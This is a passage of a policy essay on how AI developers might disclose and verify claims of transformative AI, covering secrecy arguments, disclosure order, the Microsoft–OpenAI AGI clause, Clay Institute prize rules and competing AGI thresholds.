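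A briefing is believable because the system could fail in front of important guests, and a company with a weak system would be much less willing to take that risk. Some developers will object that such a failure could ruin them, but they can reduce the risk by stating in advance what success rate they expect. If a developer predicts 60% and the system achieves 58%, the guests should be more impressed than by a flawless demonstration.

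### The argument for secrecy

Some people would prefer a developer with a transformative AI not to tell the public at all for the time being. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the public learns that the system exists, rival developers will learn it too.
2. Rivals who know about it will hurry and take fewer precautions.
3. Publicity will attract thieves.
4. A small group of informed people can make most of the necessary preparations.
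5. So the developer should tell only that group.

The first premise is true, but rivals may find out anyway. OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumour about Anthropic. Once fifty organisations have access to a model, hundreds of people know about it. Secrecy might delay rivals by a few weeks, but they might then imagine something worse than the truth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom provides the best support for the second premise. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separately considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety and goals is probably good, but openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race so close that no developer could win it while using a safety method that takes extra time. *Racing to the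 Precipice*, an earlier paper he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

That model leaves out governments and treaties. Companies and countries can't agree to slow down in response to a system they don't know exists. Bostrom's "possibly" also matters, because telling rivals how a system works helps them catch up, which is usually worse than giving them a reason to hurry by telling them what it can do.

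The third premise is true but probably adds little, because intelligence services already have good reason to target every leading AI company. Publicity matters more for a small company that nobody has heard of, and such a company should secure its weights before it says anything.

The fourth premise is the weakest. It was reasonable for Mythos, because a few dozen organisations maintain much of the world's most important software. Even then, some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, because they couldn't fix flaws as fast as it reported them. If an AI could do most office work, every employer, school and tax authority would need to prepare. Legislatures would too, but they can't debate a law about a system that their members aren't allowed to mention.

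Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagree about much of AI policy, proposed in *Time* in 2024 that a leading company should inform the public when it first observes a major new capability, even in a model it hasn't released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues worry that companies could use very powerful systems internally for a long time before outsiders find out. California now requires the largest developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, but the state keeps these summaries confidential.

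A developer can satisfy most of these concerns by keeping the design secret for as long as it likes but disclosing the system's existence on a fixed date. Outsiders would then have time to prepare, and rivals would learn little about how to build their own. Disclosure would still harm the developer somewhat, and in the earlier model of disclosure, even modest harm can keep an honest company silent. That is a good reason to legally require all developers to disclose by the date.

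### Whom to tell first

A developer that decides to tell people gradually still has to choose an order, and each possible first audience has its own advantages.

| First to know | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Everyone else hears a claim that somebody has checked. | They can't protect anyone, and checking takes time. |
| Governments | They can guard the weights and prepare laws and services. | They may restrict the system or want it for themselves. |
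| Affected industries | They can repair their own weaknesses. | They gain an advantage over competitors who weren't told. |
| The public | Nobody profits from inside knowledge. | Criminals learn at the same time as their victims. |

Telling governments has drawbacks. Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it for a set of American organisations only after the government approved. In another country, the military might take control of a company's system. Foreign governments would also learn about the system later than the government briefed first, and might trust the system less as a result.

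Early access can also give industry partners an unfair advantage. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are large, publicly traded companies, and their staff learned about Mythos weeks before other investors. US law forbids trading on such information, but the temptation to do so grows with the size of the news. Smaller competitors had to wait for protection that the partners already had. Anthropic reduced this unfairness by admitting about 150 more organisations in June, and in October it opened its security programme to any qualifying professional who applied.

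For most claims, it would be best for the developer to tell evaluators and its own government on the same day, and to make clear to the government that nobody has verified the claim yet. Officials can begin modest preparations, such as guarding the weights, while the evaluators work. If the claim holds up through two or three weeks of testing, the developer can tell the affected industries and other governments, and then the public.

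This order would depend on the kind of danger. If a model can find security flaws, software makers should hear about flaws in their own products immediately, because those flaws are dangerous even if the model is less capable than its developer thinks. Drug companies have no good claim to hear first about a model that can design drugs, because they have nothing to repair.

In computer security, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker and publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw but prevents it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. An AI developer could set a similar limit on secrecy about its own system by giving evaluators and governments a dated, sealed statement of what the system can do and letting them publish it after 90 days.

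Ninety days isn't long enough to retrain a workforce, but waiting longer might achieve little, since other developers are rarely far behind. In AISI's 2025 tests, freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cybersecurity, and by July 2026 AISI had measured a narrower gap. AISI warned that its measurements didn't show how soon downloadable models would match the latest jump by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Still, a developer that planned to keep its system secret for a year might find that another developer had released something similar before it had told the people who needed to prepare.

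## Who decides that the threshold has been reached

Experts can disagree about whether an AI is transformative in a way that more testing won't resolve. Suppose two experts accept all of the evaluators' findings about a new system, which does 95% of office tasks as well as a typical professional and at about the same cost, but can't do physical work. If office work accounts for 45% of the world's wages, the system could do work that accounts for about 43% of them. One expert uses Karnofsky's wage test, which requires more than half, and concludes that the AI isn't transformative. The other reads "comparable to the industrial revolution" more loosely and thinks 43% is plenty.

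A simple way to identify such a dispute is to ask both experts to predict how the system will do on fifty new tasks and how fast the economy will grow over the next five years. If their predictions differ, they disagree about the evidence, and the results may settle the matter. If their predictions match, they disagree only about where the threshold lies.

Mathematicians disagree about what threshold, if any, the Riemann proof reached. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Eugenia Cheng doesn't consider the proof mathematics at all, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the proof is correct. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to reaching the top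 of Everest by helicopter, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

For several years, under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, so a great deal of money depended on who could declare that this had happened. OpenAI's board alone had that power, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft reportedly worried that the board would declare AGI too early (Fortune (2025)).

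*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over the years. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement instead used a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

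Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they are a poor proxy for it. Apple made $99.8 billion in its 2022 financial year, mostly by selling phones. A general AI might earn its developer very little if several companies had one and competed on price. As reported, the test also depended on whether the systems were *able* to earn the money, so somebody would still have had to forecast their profits.

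In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration. The verdict would have had several consequences:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
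- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision that the threshold had been reached, and Microsoft stood to lose. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict only a little. For every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income and got back roughly 27 cents through its stake.

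The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, an omission that The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticized. The announcement also contains no definition of AGI, although TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* described the deal as turning AGI into a formal technical milestone. The contract did contain a definition, since the companies said in February 2026 that it was unchanged, but they hadn't published it.

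OpenAI's Sam Altman had meanwhile called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". These views are consistent with being bound by a contract that contains the term, though The Decoder found the situation ironic.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI condition on their payments with a fixed end date, although both had excellent lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI precisely. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the clause no longer applies, and they are very probably right. The panel apparently never judged anything.

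### What the panel would have needed

The panel's members would have needed the same access to the system as any serious reviewer. They would also have needed rules for reaching a verdict from what they found, and outsiders would have had to know those rules beforehand.

The definition would have had to be precise enough for two strangers to apply it the same way. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. The companies would also have had to say whether a system still counts as highly autonomous if a person checks its output once a day.

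The panel would also need a fixed standard of proof. Suppose five members each think there is a 70% chance that the system meets the definition. All five would vote yes if the rule is "more likely than not", but no if it is 95% confidence. A newspaper would report either result as a unanimous verdict, and readers wouldn't know that the members held the same beliefs in both cases.

Neither company should have been able to choose the panel alone. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. The same method would have worked well here, provided the third member had no financial interest in either company.

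The companies would also have had to limit how often OpenAI could declare that it had reached the threshold, because a panel that sometimes makes mistakes will eventually approve a premature declaration if it reviews enough of them. Requiring OpenAI to wait a year after a refusal would have removed most of this risk.

Finally, the panel would have had to publish its reasons, including any dissent. A yes without reasons would have settled the question under the contract, but it would have been much less useful to a government, which might have needed a different definition.

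### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, did publish its procedure. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution has to get through these steps:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, publishes the solution.
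2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The institute decides whether mathematicians generally accept it, for example by looking at the papers, conferences and awards devoted to it.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem.
5. The committee reports, and the institute decides.

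The institute keeps its deliberations secret for up to fifty years and doesn't have to explain its decisions to anyone. Mathematicians can accept this, though it sounds as bad as the AGI panel, because the proof itself is public. If the institute made an obvious mistake, thousands of people could point it out. Outsiders couldn't check the decision of a panel that had examined a secret AI in the same way. The institute also has no financial reason to accept a proof, since doing so costs it $1 million.

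The process is slow. The institute has awarded only one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman in 2010, eight years after he posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

The Riemann proof has exposed a gap in the rules. Lean's developers certified the proof within a day, but no journal had published a full account by December 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The two-year wait therefore hasn't begun, and if a journal published the account in mid-2027, the earliest possible prize would come in mid-2029. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution faces the same wait, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). The Clay Institute can relax its conditions for journals if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, but it would have to change the rules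 to shorten the wait.

Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether Levent Alpöge can have the prize. It will take up the question once formal verification is complete. Under the rules, the institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may share the prize with whoever had them. The rules don't cover the case where a machine supplied the insights.

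Bridson thinks people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability, and he called mathematics the canary in the coal mine for science and society, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. So he isn't hesitating because he doubts the technology. He can accept what Claude did and still not know whether it meets a rule that nobody wrote with Claude in mind. A definition of transformative AI would probably have a similar problem, even if it were written with as much care as the institute took.

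### Written thresholds for AI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people instead of setting a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately. It classed AlphaFold as a Superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT as an Emerging general one.

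With such a scale, two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI might quickly agree that it is Expert at programming and Emerging at running a project. But the paper provides no test and does not specify what share of tasks a system must master to count as general at a given level.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter standard for its surveys. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. Anyone who cites that date against a developer's claim should first check whether the claim was that demanding, because a system could transform the economy and still fall short of this standard in one occupation, such as diplomacy.

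| Threshold | What the system must be able to do | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's wage test | Do the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages, unaided and at about human cost | Yes |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Microsoft contract, as reported in 2024 | Generate about $100 billion in profit | Only as a source of profit |
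| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | Match the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |

A single word in a definition can move the threshold a long way. Fortune describes OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, but the word "cognitive" isn't in OpenAI's Charter. An AI that can't do physical work could meet Fortune's version, but to meet the Charter's it would have to do enough other valuable work to make up for all the building, nursing, farming and cleaning it can't do.

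### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. He added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science). Nobody can check his suggestion yet, because it predicts what people will say later. Karnofsky's definition has a similar difficulty.

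Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 games (with OpenAI's memory features), so the foundation had more reason than most to agree with Brockman. But its president, Greg Kamradt, pointed out that the foundation had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it wouldn't be proof of AGI. Critics often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts after a machine succeeds, but ARC Prize had stated this limit beforehand.

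Other critics disputed the evidence itself. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also dropped in the rankings on a test of realistic workplace tasks. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford noticed that OpenAI had changed Astra's published hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. They suspected the company of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to get better numbers. Outsiders could settle this part of the dispute by running the tests again.

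OpenAI's own figures also suggest that Astra doesn't meet the definition of AGI in the company's Charter. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an AI can complete business tasks that take several steps in different programs. The result isn't decisive without a human score for comparison, but a system that fails more than half of such tasks probably doesn't outperform people at most valuable work.

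Gary Marcus was disputing within days that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. He had set out his own standards long before. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 no AI would pass more than two of five tests:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
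- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk didn't take Marcus's bet. AI's recent work in Lean suggests that it is close to passing the last test, converting written mathematical proofs into formal ones, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still seems out of reach. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which scores systems in ten areas against a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored a little under 60% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. A developer therefore knows fairly well what it would have to show Marcus, which isn't true of most skeptics.

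### Musk, LeCun and the car

When Musk took the Riemann proof to mean that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training, and that the comparison with cats was also embarrassing. Other users objected that a 17-year-old learner driver has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers (NDTV (2026)).

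LeCun and his critics could both be right about self-driving cars. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a person could. Today's driverless taxis work only in areas and conditions that their operators have approved.

Musk and LeCun were in effect arguing about the threshold. Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the term "superintelligence", defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A single proof can't show that, so Musk's conclusion doesn't follow. But LeCun's examples are a poor test of whether an AI is transformative. Karnofsky's AI scientist wouldn't need to be able to drive. Driving matters under Karnofsky's wage test, because many people are paid to do it, but it hardly matters under DeepMind's levels or the Forecasting Research Institute's standard.

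NDTV notes that researchers have no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence. Until they do, people who disagree about whether a system has reached one can each be right by their own definition.

### Should everyone wait for the effects?

Some people would skip all these definitions and look at the world instead. In the podcast in which he dismissed AGI milestones, Nadella proposed that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. The argument for waiting until something like that happens runs roughly as follows:

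1. A transformative AI is one that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Impressive abilities often change society much less than people expect.
3. So a system's abilities can't show that it is transformative, and only its effects can.
4. People shouldn't act on the claim until something has shown it to be true.
5. So they should wait for the effects.

The first premise is the definition of transformative AI, although Ajeya Cotra defines the term only by what a system *could* cause. Morris and colleagues likewise judge AGI by a system's potential, because laws and public attitudes can delay deployment for reasons unrelated to what the system can do.

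There is good evidence for the second premise. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found no corresponding increase in downloads. Someone who measured only the code would have expected a far larger change in what people use.

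The gap is about what one would expect if AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, and programmers wrote it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. The other 64% includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. The gap is therefore weak evidence that a more capable system wouldn't raise releases much further. An AI that sped up the remaining work just as much would raise releases by the full 180%, provided people wanted the software.

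Older technologies took longer still. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David describes how slowly American factories adopted electricity. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. A skeptic could have cited that figure accurately and still badly underestimated electricity. It took some twenty more years for the share to reach about half, because factories had to be redesigned to get the most out of electric motors.

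The third premise goes too far. Abilities can't prove that an AI is transformative, but they can make it much more likely, and experts can study the obstacles separately. Effects are also harder to interpret than the argument assumes. If the economy normally grows by 3% a year, give or take 1.5 percentage points, and AI adds one point, it would take about nine years of data to distinguish the increase from ordinary fluctuations. Economists would then argue about whether AI had caused it. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious at once, even without expert judgment.

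We should reject the fourth premise. If governments waited two years to judge an AI, as the Clay Institute does with a proof, an economy growing at the rate in Cotra's definition would be 74% larger by the time they decided. They would spend the time they had to prepare on confirming that they needed to. And if the first clear effect were a disaster, governments that waited for it would be too late to prevent it.

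People who want to wait can fairly reply that governments would have wasted a lot of money if they had acted on every confident prediction about AI since the 1950s. That is a good argument against drastic measures, but not against cheap ones. If a plan for mass retraining costs $2 billion and would save $40 billion if the claim is true, a government should pay for it once it thinks the chance of that is above 5%. The same government shouldn't stop training doctors on the grounds that AI will replace them unless it is almost certain, because a mistake would leave the country short of doctors for a decade.
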